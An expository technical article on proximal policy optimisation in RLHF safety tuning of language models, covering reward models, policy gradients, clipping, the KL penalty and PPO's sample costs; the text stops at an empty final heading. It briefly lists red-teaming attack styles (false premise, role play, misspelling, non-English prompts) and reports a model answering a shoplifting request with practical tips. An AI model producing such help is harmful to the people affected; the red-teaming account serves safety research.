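# Proximal policy optimisation in the safety tuning of language models, and the limits set by its sample cost

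## How language models are trained from human preferences

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, is best known as the last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers first used to turn large language models into dialogue assistants. In RLHF, people choose between responses from a language model, developers train a second model to predict those choices, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the first model so that the second scores its responses higher. Developers use RLHF both to make assistants more useful and for safety tuning, which trains them to avoid harmful responses.

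RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on written examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Judgements of harm are mostly left to RLHF because no program can check them the way it can check a sum.

### Pretraining and demonstrations

A large language model starts out as a predictor of text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and during pretraining it learns from a very large body of writing to give a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of what came before:

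$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

To produce text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

This objective does not require a model to answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model, continuing the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name and then ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of the year 2009. The same happens with harmful requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3 how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and it returned a list of further questions, one of them about getting away with murder. The model was continuing the text as a web page might, not refusing the request.

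The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. Paid workers, usually called labellers, write demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and the response a good assistant should give. Training then continues on these responses with the same next-token objective. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an openly released chat model, includes two demonstrations. One prompt asks for a poem to help the user remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, and the labeller wrote ten rhyming lines. The other asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast of the user, and the labeller politely refused and offered constructive feedback.

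A model can learn a lot from demonstrations. Meta's researchers checked 180 examples by hand and found that the tuned model's responses were often as good as those written by labellers. This gave them a reason to have labellers write fewer demonstrations and spend more of their time judging responses.

Judging a response is easier than writing one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using simulated robots and Atari games, to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate. Few people could steer an oddly shaped simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can say which of two short clips looks more like one. The gap between judging and demonstrating is smaller in language, but it still exists. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that qualities such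 as tone or harmlessness seldom have a single correct response that a labeller could write. Meta's researchers explain their results by suggesting that labellers vary a good deal in how they write and arguably less in how they compare, and that they can usefully compare responses better than any they could have written, though the researchers did not test this explanation separately.

Imitation also has faults even when the writers are good. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, named three in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It rewards the model for copying poor demonstrations as well as good ones. And the model trains only on continuing text written by people but in use has to continue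 its own, so its performance can degrade as the text gets longer.

A further difficulty for safety is that a set of demonstrations contains no bad responses marked as bad. Suppose a labeller demonstrates a refusal to write a scam email. Training raises the probability of that refusal and lowers the total probability of all other responses, but the objective does not distinguish a working scam email from an equally good refusal in different words.

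Demonstrations can still help reduce harm. In one set of human ratings collected by Ouyang and colleagues, the model tuned only on demonstrations was the least toxic of those tested. Raters also liked it least, and the researchers suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate responses. A model can be harmless by saying very little, so a low rate of harm is hard to interpret without knowing how useful the responses were.

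### The three stages

The full method described by Ouyang and colleagues has three stages: demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning. Two requests from *Llama 2*, a harmless one for a poem about the elements and a harmful one for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, show what each stage does. The responses from before and after training are Meta's, but the pairs in the second stage are invented for illustration.

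After fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are responses written by labellers, the model treats a request as something to answer. It writes a poem when asked for one. At this stage, an early version of Meta's model also wrote a scam email on request, in which a traveller who had been robbed of everything begged for money and promised to pay it back.

**The reward model.** In each comparison, a labeller sees a prompt with two responses from the model and picks the better one. If one response to the poem prompt covers all ten elements and the other leaves out boron, the labeller picks the complete one. If one response to the email prompt is the traveller's plea and the other declines and gives a reason, a labeller instructed to choose the safer response picks the refusal. The reward model learns from many comparisons to give any response a score that predicts human preference. It is usually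 a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced so that it outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token.

**Reinforcement learning.** No labeller takes part in this stage. The training program draws a prompt, the language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Poems with all ten elements therefore become more probable. So do refusals to write the email, because when the model happens to refuse, the refusal scores higher than the plea. Meta's final model refused the request, called it unethical and potentially illegal, and suggested legitimate ways of communicating online. This illustrates the kind of change that safety tuning aims for, but it does not show how much of the change came from PPO, because the researchers picked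 the example and the two versions of the model are several rounds of training apart.

Developers vary this procedure. They can repeat the second and third stages, with new comparisons of the improved model's responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic left out the human demonstrations and began with a model they had adapted by a technique close to prompting.

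### From comparisons to scores

A comparison yields only an order, while reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn the results of paired contests into ratings. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

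The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A difference of 1 gives $1/(1 + 0.368)$, or about 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. In the conversion Bai and colleagues use, one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

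Training fits the reward model's scores to the labellers' choices. The loss for each comparison is $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, so the reward model learns most from the comparisons it gets wrong. If it scores the refusal one point above the scam email, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the refusal one point below, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the difference in scores is about 2.7 times as strong.

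The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change its predictions. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations average zero. A score of 2 means that a response is better than one scoring 1 in these labellers' judgement, but not necessarily that it is safe. When both responses in a pair are harmful, a labeller who must choose between them will pick a harmful one.

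The formula's assumption about people holds only roughly. It implies that labellers almost never err when the gap in quality is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. Bai and colleagues compared predicted preferences with actual ones and found that reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness matched the formula very well, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harm were slightly under-confident. They also found that the scores become less reliable as training pushes them higher.

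### Policies, rollouts and episodes

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Here the policy is the language model, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ above, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A rollout is one response that the policy generates during training and that is then scored. The reward is that score, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training began with.

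An episode is one complete run from start to end. In a video game it may last for thousands of moves, with points awarded along the way. In dialogue training it is usually one prompt, one response and one score, after which the program moves on to an unrelated prompt. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment", by analogy with a slot machine, where each pull gives one payout. A longer conversation is usually treated the same way, with the earlier turns counted as part of the prompt. Stiennon and colleagues treat each token as a separate step, but their reward model scores only the finished summary. A response of several hundred tokens thus receives a single score, which does not show how much each word contributed.

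PPO is an on-policy method, meaning it learns only from responses generated by the current policy or a very recent version of it. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, learns from text that somebody else wrote. On-policy training corrects the mistakes the model actually makes, in the contexts where it makes them. It is also limited to the responses the policy generates during training, because no others receive a score.

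### What safety tuning adds

None of the three stages deals specifically with harm. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when judging outputs for training. The method worked as designed and trained InstructGPT to match those judgements, and the model answered the question about stealing from a grocery store with a paragraph of practical tips.

Safety tuning adds prompts that invite harm and judgements about harm. Many of the prompts come from red teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model behave badly. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to get the model to help with something like a bank robbery or to use toxic language, and to mark the more harmful of two responses at each turn. Meta's labellers followed a plan that varied the topic, such as crime, hateful conduct or unqualified medical advice, and the style of attack, such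 as a false premise, role play, deliberate misspelling or a language other than English. Because topics and styles can be combined, there are far more possible hostile prompts than harms. Meta's researchers used these prompts both for the comparisons and in the reinforcement-learning stage, where the policy generated rollouts on them.

The judgements differ between developers. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful, while Meta gave its labellers written guidelines and asked for the safest response. In both cases, the reward model learns the standard of a particular group of labellers following the instructions they were given.

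### Three kinds of sample cost

Complaints that PPO needs too many samples can refer to any of three costs:

- **Comparisons**, which developers buy from people. Each takes a person's time and attention, and in red teaming it may also expose that person to upsetting material.
- **Rollouts**, which the policy generates and the reward model scores. They require prompts but no human labels.
- **Compute**, the processor time spent on generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the policy. It grows with the size of the model and the length of the responses as well as with the number of rollouts.

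A reward model allows a policy to train on many rollouts without a person rating each one. Christiano and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to have people supply the reward directly; with a learned reward, they needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of what their agents did. "Sample efficiency", the improvement gained per unit of data, is therefore ambiguous unless the unit is specified, since it could mean rollouts or human comparisons. An algorithm that needs half as many rollouts saves compute, but the reward model still has the same number of comparisons from which to learn what people consider harmful.

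Meta's researchers call safety "inherently a long-tail problem", because the difficulty lies in a small number of very specific cases. Samples are scarcest for these cases. A harmful response that the policy produces very rarely may never appear in the rollouts, and a hostile prompt that no red-teamer thought of is missing from both the comparisons and the rollouts. How far the three costs limit safety tuning on such outputs and prompts depends on where each limit comes from. Some limits may be specific to PPO, and a better algorithm could remove them. Others come from human labelling, or apply to any method that learns only from what it samples, and would remain if PPO were replaced.

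## How PPO changes a language model

PPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it uses rollouts to estimate which small changes to the model's parameters would raise the expected reward. The estimates are noisy, and a single oversized update can ruin the model. Most of PPO's components address these two problems. Developers added a few more when they adapted the algorithm from simulated robots to text.

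### The policy gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters, the numbers that training can change. For a prompt $x$, the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses and $R$ is the reward. Training cannot trace the reward back into the policy in the usual way, because a random draw of tokens lies between them. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*, generating discrete tokens makes the objective non-differentiable along that route. The probabilities themselves do have derivatives, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

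$$\nabla J = \sum_y R\, \nabla \pi_\theta = \sum_y \pi_\theta\, R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over responses that the policy generates, so a program can estimate it from a batch of rollouts. The factor $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make a response more probable, and the reward model contributes only a number that scales this move.

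A small example shows how noisy the estimate is. Suppose the request for a scam email has only two possible responses: a refusal, which scores 3, and the email, which scores 1. The policy refuses with probability 0.2, given by the logistic function of a single parameter $z$. A sampled refusal then gives a gradient estimate of $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$, and a sampled email gives $1 \times (-0.2) = -0.2$. Their average, weighted by probability, is 0.32, which is the true gradient. But the policy samples the email four times in five, and the update then makes the email more probable because its score is positive.

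Subtracting a baseline, the expected score, fixes this. The baseline here is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4$. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, which is +1.6 for the refusal and −0.4 for the email. The two estimates become 1.28 and 0.08, which still average 0.32, but both now make refusal more likely. Their standard deviation falls from 1.04 to 0.48, so the program needs only about a fifth as many rollouts for the same precision.

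The saving can be much larger, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. If both scores were ten points higher, the standard deviation without a baseline would be 5.04, and the program would need 110 times as many rollouts as it would with a baseline.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ does not bias the gradient estimate, as long as $b$ does not depend on the response. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, the baseline term averages to zero, as Lambert shows: $\mathbb{E}[b\, \nabla \log \pi] = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$.

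### The value model

With a single baseline per prompt, every token in a response still gets the same advantage, so a clumsy sentence in a good refusal gets as much credit as the rest. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, explain that the noise in the gradient estimate grows with the length of an episode because the effect of each action is mixed with the effects of the others.

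PPO therefore trains a second network, the value model. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, written $s_t$, it predicts the reward still to come, $V(s_t)$. If the prediction rises after a token, the token was probably a good one. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) turns these predictions into an advantage for every token:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

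Here $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ is how much better the expected outcome looks after that token than before it. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. Lambert reports that developers almost always set it to 1 for language models, since the score applies to the response as a whole. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later values of $\delta$ count towards a token's advantage.

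Suppose the value model predicts 1.4 before the response and 2.8 after the policy writes the opening words of a refusal, and the finished refusal scores 3. If the opening and the remainder count as one step each, the surprises are 1.4 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0$, the opening gets an advantage of 1.4, its own surprise. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets 1.6, the final score minus the first prediction. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it gets 1.59.

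The choice of $\lambda$ matters more when the value model is wrong. If it predicted only 1.0 after the opening words, their advantage with $\lambda = 0$ would be −0.4, and training would discourage the start of a good refusal. With $\lambda = 1$ the advantage would still be 1.6, because the intermediate prediction cancels, but the estimate would be noisier because it would depend on every randomly sampled token in the rest of the response. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise. More samples reduce noise, but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

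The value model learns from the same rollouts as the policy. After each batch, training reduces the squared difference between the value model's predictions and the rewards that followed. Some of PPO's successors omit the value model and compare several responses to the same prompt instead.

### Why the size of an update matters

The policy gradient gives the direction of the parameter update, but not its size. It holds exactly only for the policy that generated the rollouts, so after one step the batch is, strictly speaking, out of date.

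Importance sampling allows some reuse. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that generated the batch, and let

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

be the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability then. Multiplying each advantage by this ratio gives more weight to tokens that the current policy would choose more often. The average of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ over the batch is known as the surrogate objective, because training maximises it in place of the true expected reward.

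Maximising the surrogate can change the policy too much. If a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, the surrogate keeps rising until the token's probability reaches 1 and the ratio reaches 10. The advantage might have been a fluke of one rollout. Even if it was accurate, the policy would by then be producing text very different from the batch, and the batch holds little information about such text. The next batch is then sampled from the damaged policy.

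Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how far one can safely go. The surrogate matches the true objective for very small steps, and they proved a bound for larger ones:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \cdot \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the surrogate plus the old policy's expected reward. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ are. It is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$, and it is zero only when the two are identical. At the old policy the right-hand side equals the current expected reward, so any update that raises the right-hand side must also raise the true expected reward.

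Taken literally, the bound is too cautious to use. The constant is $C = 4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ here is the largest possible advantage. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is 39,600, which would permit only tiny steps, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the usual value for language models. Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a constraint. Their algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), maximises the surrogate while keeping the average divergence below a chosen limit $\delta$, which defines the trust region. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for language models, with a whole response as one action and the maximum taken over prompts.

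TRPO needs more than ordinary gradient steps to solve the constrained problem, so at each update it approximates the constraint with a quadratic function and uses a special solver. TRPO also does not work with some common network designs, such as those in which the policy and value model share parameters.

### The clipped objective

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) dropped the constraint and changed the surrogate so that large moves stop paying:

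$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$ with the nearer endpoint. The clip range $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2 and is not the same $\epsilon$ as in the bound. Ordinary gradient ascent can maximise this objective, and adapting an existing policy-gradient program to use it requires changing only a few lines of code.

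Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it. If some steps on the batch raise that probability to 0.13, the ratio is 1.3, and if they lower it to 0.07, the ratio is 0.7.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| −2 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | lowers the probability |
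| +2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | raises the probability |
| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |

In the first row, the token was good and training has already made it 30 per cent more probable. The term is capped at $1.2 \times 2 = 2.4$, so its gradient is zero and the token no longer affects the update. In the second row, the token was bad but has become more probable, perhaps as a side effect of changes to other tokens. The minimum is the unclipped −2.6, so the gradient still acts to make the token less probable. Clipping therefore removes a token's gradient only when its probability has already moved far enough in the right direction, and never blocks a correction.

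The clipping range is proportional to the token's starting probability. A token at 0.10 can rise to 0.12 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. If each batch raised the rarer token's probability by 20%, it would take about 25 batches to reach 0.10. Lambert describes this as a weakness of clipping each token separately, because rare but important tokens can lose their gradient just when the model should be learning to produce them.

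Clipping is also a looser limit than TRPO's constraint. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region. A term's gradient disappears only after the ratio has left the range, so one large step can move the ratio well outside it, and the term then has no gradient to bring it back.

A limit on each token also does not amount to a limit on the whole response. If each of 200 tokens has a ratio of 1.02, well inside the clipping range, the whole response becomes $1.02^{200}$, or about 52, times as probable.

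Clipping worked well on the problems Schulman and colleagues designed it for. They tested several versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with a range of 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. The version with neither averaged −0.39, because on one task the policy became far worse than random. These policies were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units. The result is good evidence that unlimited reuse of a batch is dangerous, but weaker evidence that a large pretrained model needs this particular safeguard.

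### How often PPO can reuse a rollout

At the first gradient step after sampling, the current policy is the same as the old policy, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. The update is an ordinary policy-gradient step. Clipping can affect the update from the second step on, as the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch.

Clipping therefore allows several steps on one batch. Lambert gives one to four steps as common practice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of PPO to a language model, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) passed over each batch four times. Ouyang and colleagues passed over each batch once when they trained InstructGPT, but they split its 512 rollouts into eight minibatches and took a step on each. Although each rollout was used only once, clipping could still act on the last seven minibatches because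 earlier steps had already changed the policy.

PPO discards the batch after these few passes. By then, more and more tokens have reached the edge of the range and provide no gradient. For the others, the advantages compare each token with what the old policy would have done, and this comparison becomes less relevant as the policy changes. The batch also contains only the old policy's responses, so if the update has given the model a new habit, such as refusing in a strange way, only fresh sampling can reveal it. PPO therefore gets somewhat more out of each rollout than the plain policy gradient does, but it cannot learn from a large store of old rollouts, and reusing them does not reduce the number of human comparisons needed.

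### What language models need in addition

A language model starts PPO training with behaviour worth keeping, whereas a robot in a simulator starts from random behaviour. The language model's reward also comes from another model, which can be wrong, rather than from a simulator.

The main addition is the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted from the score a term that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen copy of the model that training started from, the reference model:

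$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The deduction, averaged over the policy's own responses, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues say that it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable, and that it keeps the responses varied. In their experiments on style, it also kept the text coherent. The labellers judged only whether a continuation was, for example, happy, so without the deduction the policy could have scored highly with incoherent text.

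Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the program can apply the penalty token by token. Each token gets a reward of $-\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, computed from that token's probabilities alone, and the last token also gets the reward model's score. If the reference model gives a token probability 0.10 and the policy gives it 0.13, then with $\beta = 0.02$, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, the deduction is $0.02 \times \log 1.3$, or about 0.005. The value model learns to predict the reward after these deductions.

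Clipping and the KL penalty both compare the policy with an earlier version of itself, but they use different versions. Clipping uses the policy that generated the current batch, which changes every iteration, so it limits how fast the policy changes. The policy could still take a thousand small steps, all within the clip range, and end up very far from where it began. The KL penalty discourages this by comparing the policy with the reference model, which does not change.

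The right value of $\beta$ is hard to know in advance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments they therefore set a target distance and adjusted $\beta$ automatically during training to reach it.

Ouyang and colleagues also initialised the value model from the reward model, so that it began with some ability to predict which text scores well. Both models had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. Larger reward models were less stable to train, which made them poor starting points for a value model.

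Finally, PPO can damage abilities that the reward does not measure. After PPO, Ouyang and colleagues' models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, among them reading comprehension and translation from French to English. The researchers' remedy, which they call PPO-ptx, mixes in some of the original pretraining:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + c\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

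For each minibatch, the program computes the PPO gradient and the gradient for predicting ordinary pretraining text, multiplies the second by $c = 27.8$, and adds the two. The researchers used eight times as many pretraining examples as rollouts. Adding the pretraining gradient greatly reduced the drops in performance on the public tests without lowering the labellers' ratings. The models that OpenAI named InstructGPT were trained with this method, called PPO-ptx.

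With these additions, PPO needs four networks:

| Network | What it does | Does PPO update it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates the responses; the model that developers want to keep | Yes |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come at each token, for the advantage | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | No |
| Reference model | Gives the token probabilities from which the KL penalty measures drift | No |

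The program stores the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens when it generates them, so it does not need a fifth network for the old policy in the clipping ratio.

### The optimal policy

Clipping affects how training proceeds, but the reward and the KL penalty determine where it is heading. That destination has an exact formula. For a single prompt, training seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

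$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Now define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective becomes

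$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also proves. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence.

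Training is still necessary even though the formula is known, because the formula includes $Z$, a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation. They found a way to make it cancel, which became the basis of an alternative to PPO.

For safety, the useful quantity is the odds of a harmful response against a safe one. Dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other removes $Z$:

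$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{harmful})}{\pi^*(\text{safe})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{harmful})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{safe})} \times e^{-(r_{\text{safe}} - r_{\text{harmful}})/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward gap of 1, the last factor is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045. If the reference model writes the scam email 80 per cent of the time and otherwise refuses, the odds of the email fall from 4 to about 0.00018. The optimal policy still writes it about once in 5,500 attempts.

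This is a very strong effect for a modest difference in score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 means that labellers would prefer the refusal about 73 per cent of the time, and the optimal policy turns that preference into near-certainty. Harmful responses remain possible, however, because the reference model gives every token, and therefore every response, some probability, and the optimal policy only multiplies that probability by a positive factor. A smaller $\beta$ or a larger gap makes this factor smaller, but no finite setting makes it zero.

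The factor also depends on the reward model's scores. If the reward model mistakenly scores a harmful response one point above the safe one, the odds of the harmful response rise by a factor of 22,000 with the same $\beta$. If it scores the two equally, the odds stay the same as in the reference model, however long training continues.

Training may also stop short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap for a small model of 124 million parameters, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million rollouts, PPO's policy still earned noticeably less than the optimal policy at the same KL divergence, and further training closed most of the gap. They could make the comparison only at small divergences, because at larger ones the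 responses that the optimal policy favours are too rare in samples from the reference model. A trained model may therefore produce a harmful response more often than the formula for the optimal policy implies.

### One training iteration

The steps below put the parts together, including the optional pretraining term. The program repeats them with new prompts until training ends.

```text
GENERATE
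  Draw a batch of prompts.
  For each prompt, let the policy generate one response.
  Store the log-probability that the policy gave each token (old_logp).

SCORE
  For each response:
    score    = reward model's score for the finished response
    ref_logp = reference model's log-probability for each token
    reward at each token = -beta * (old_logp - ref_logp)
    add score to the reward at the last token

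To estimate advantages, PPO uses a value model to predict, at each token, the reward still to come. It then combines these predictions with the rewards using generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which gives one advantage per token. PPO also adds up the rewards that actually followed each token to get that token's return.

UPDATE
  Repeat for one or a few passes over the batch:
    Split the batch into minibatches. For each minibatch:
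      new_logp = current policy's log-probability for each token
      ratio    = exp(new_logp - old_logp)      (1 at the first step)
      gain     = min(ratio * advantage,
                     clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) * advantage)
      Change the policy to raise the average gain
        (PPO-ptx: also to raise c * log-probability of pretraining text).
      Change the value model to reduce (prediction - return)^2.

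DISCARD
  Throw away the responses, scores and advantages.
  Keep the updated policy and value model.
  The reward model and the reference model stay as they were.
```

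## Why PPO was chosen for dialogue models, and what has replaced it

Most developers of dialogue models adopted PPO from earlier work on learning from human comparisons, and seldom argued for it at length. That earlier work had taken its algorithms from research on robotics and games. Later researchers tested which of PPO's components are needed to train a language model, and the methods that succeeded it leave several out.

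### From games and robots to dialogue

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with TRPO and Atari players with advantage actor-critic (A2C), not PPO. A2C is a simpler policy-gradient method that has a value model but neither clipping nor a trust region. They wrote that any algorithm suited to the task would do, but they wanted one that tolerates a changing reward, because their reward model kept changing as new comparisons arrived. Policy gradients had coped with this in earlier work, which is a reason to use them in general but not to choose PPO over other policy-gradient methods.

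PPO appeared in the same year, 2017. In its announcement, OpenAI said PPO was already its default reinforcement-learning algorithm because it was easy to use and performed well. OpenAI said that ACER, which learns from stored experience, did marginally better on Atari games but was far more complicated, and that TRPO did not combine easily with extra loss terms or shared parameters. Schulman and colleagues added that PPO had needed less experience than TRPO in their experiments. Overall, they claimed that PPO struck a good balance between sample use, simplicity and running time, but not that it used the fewest samples. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that policy gradient methods often take millions or billions of steps to learn simple tasks.

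Ziegler and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied PPO to the language model GPT-2 two years later. They used an implementation that OpenAI had released, kept the default values for most settings and, in describing their method, gave no reason for choosing PPO. Alec Radford co-wrote both this paper and the PPO paper, so familiarity is a plausible explanation, but this is an inference.

Stiennon and colleagues kept PPO for summarisation but gave the value model entirely separate parameters, because its updates could otherwise partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. This gave up one of the advantages OpenAI had claimed for PPO over TRPO, the ability to share parameters. The other advantage, compatibility with extra loss terms, became useful when Ouyang and colleagues added their pretraining term.

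By 2022, precedent was enough to justify using PPO. Ouyang and colleagues write that they used it following Stiennon and colleagues, and give no other reason. Anthropic's researchers did give a technical reason for using it on their assistant that year, but only in a single clause saying that it would stabilise training.

Two other dialogue models of the period suggest that developers could have chosen an algorithm other than PPO. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind assistant with 70 billion parameters that could search the web. Its developers used A2C, which they call equivalent to REINFORCE with a baseline, the plain policy gradient with an expected score subtracted. They also tried V-MPO, a more elaborate algorithm, and found that it used more compute without a significant gain. Sparrow still learned rules about harm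 without PPO's clipping, since people who tried to provoke it into breaking its rules succeeded less often than they did with a version guided only by a prompt.

*Llama 2* reports that Meta's researchers used only rejection sampling until the fourth version of their model, when they began running PPO after it. In rejection sampling, the model generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model selects the best, and supervised fine-tuning uses the selected responses. PPO generates one response per prompt but updates the policy after every batch, so later responses come from the updated model. The third version, trained without PPO, already beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and harmlessness when scored by Meta's own reward models. The researchers admit that these reward models may favour Meta's model. Even so, rejection sampling had evidently produced a good part of the improvement.

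PPO is simpler than TRPO, as claimed, because it needs only ordinary gradient steps. The claimed improvement in performance is harder to credit to the algorithm. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO came from what they call code-level optimisations, meaning details that appear only in implementations or that papers mention in passing. Stability, the remaining reason, is the one later researchers tested most directly on language models.

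### InstructGPT's results

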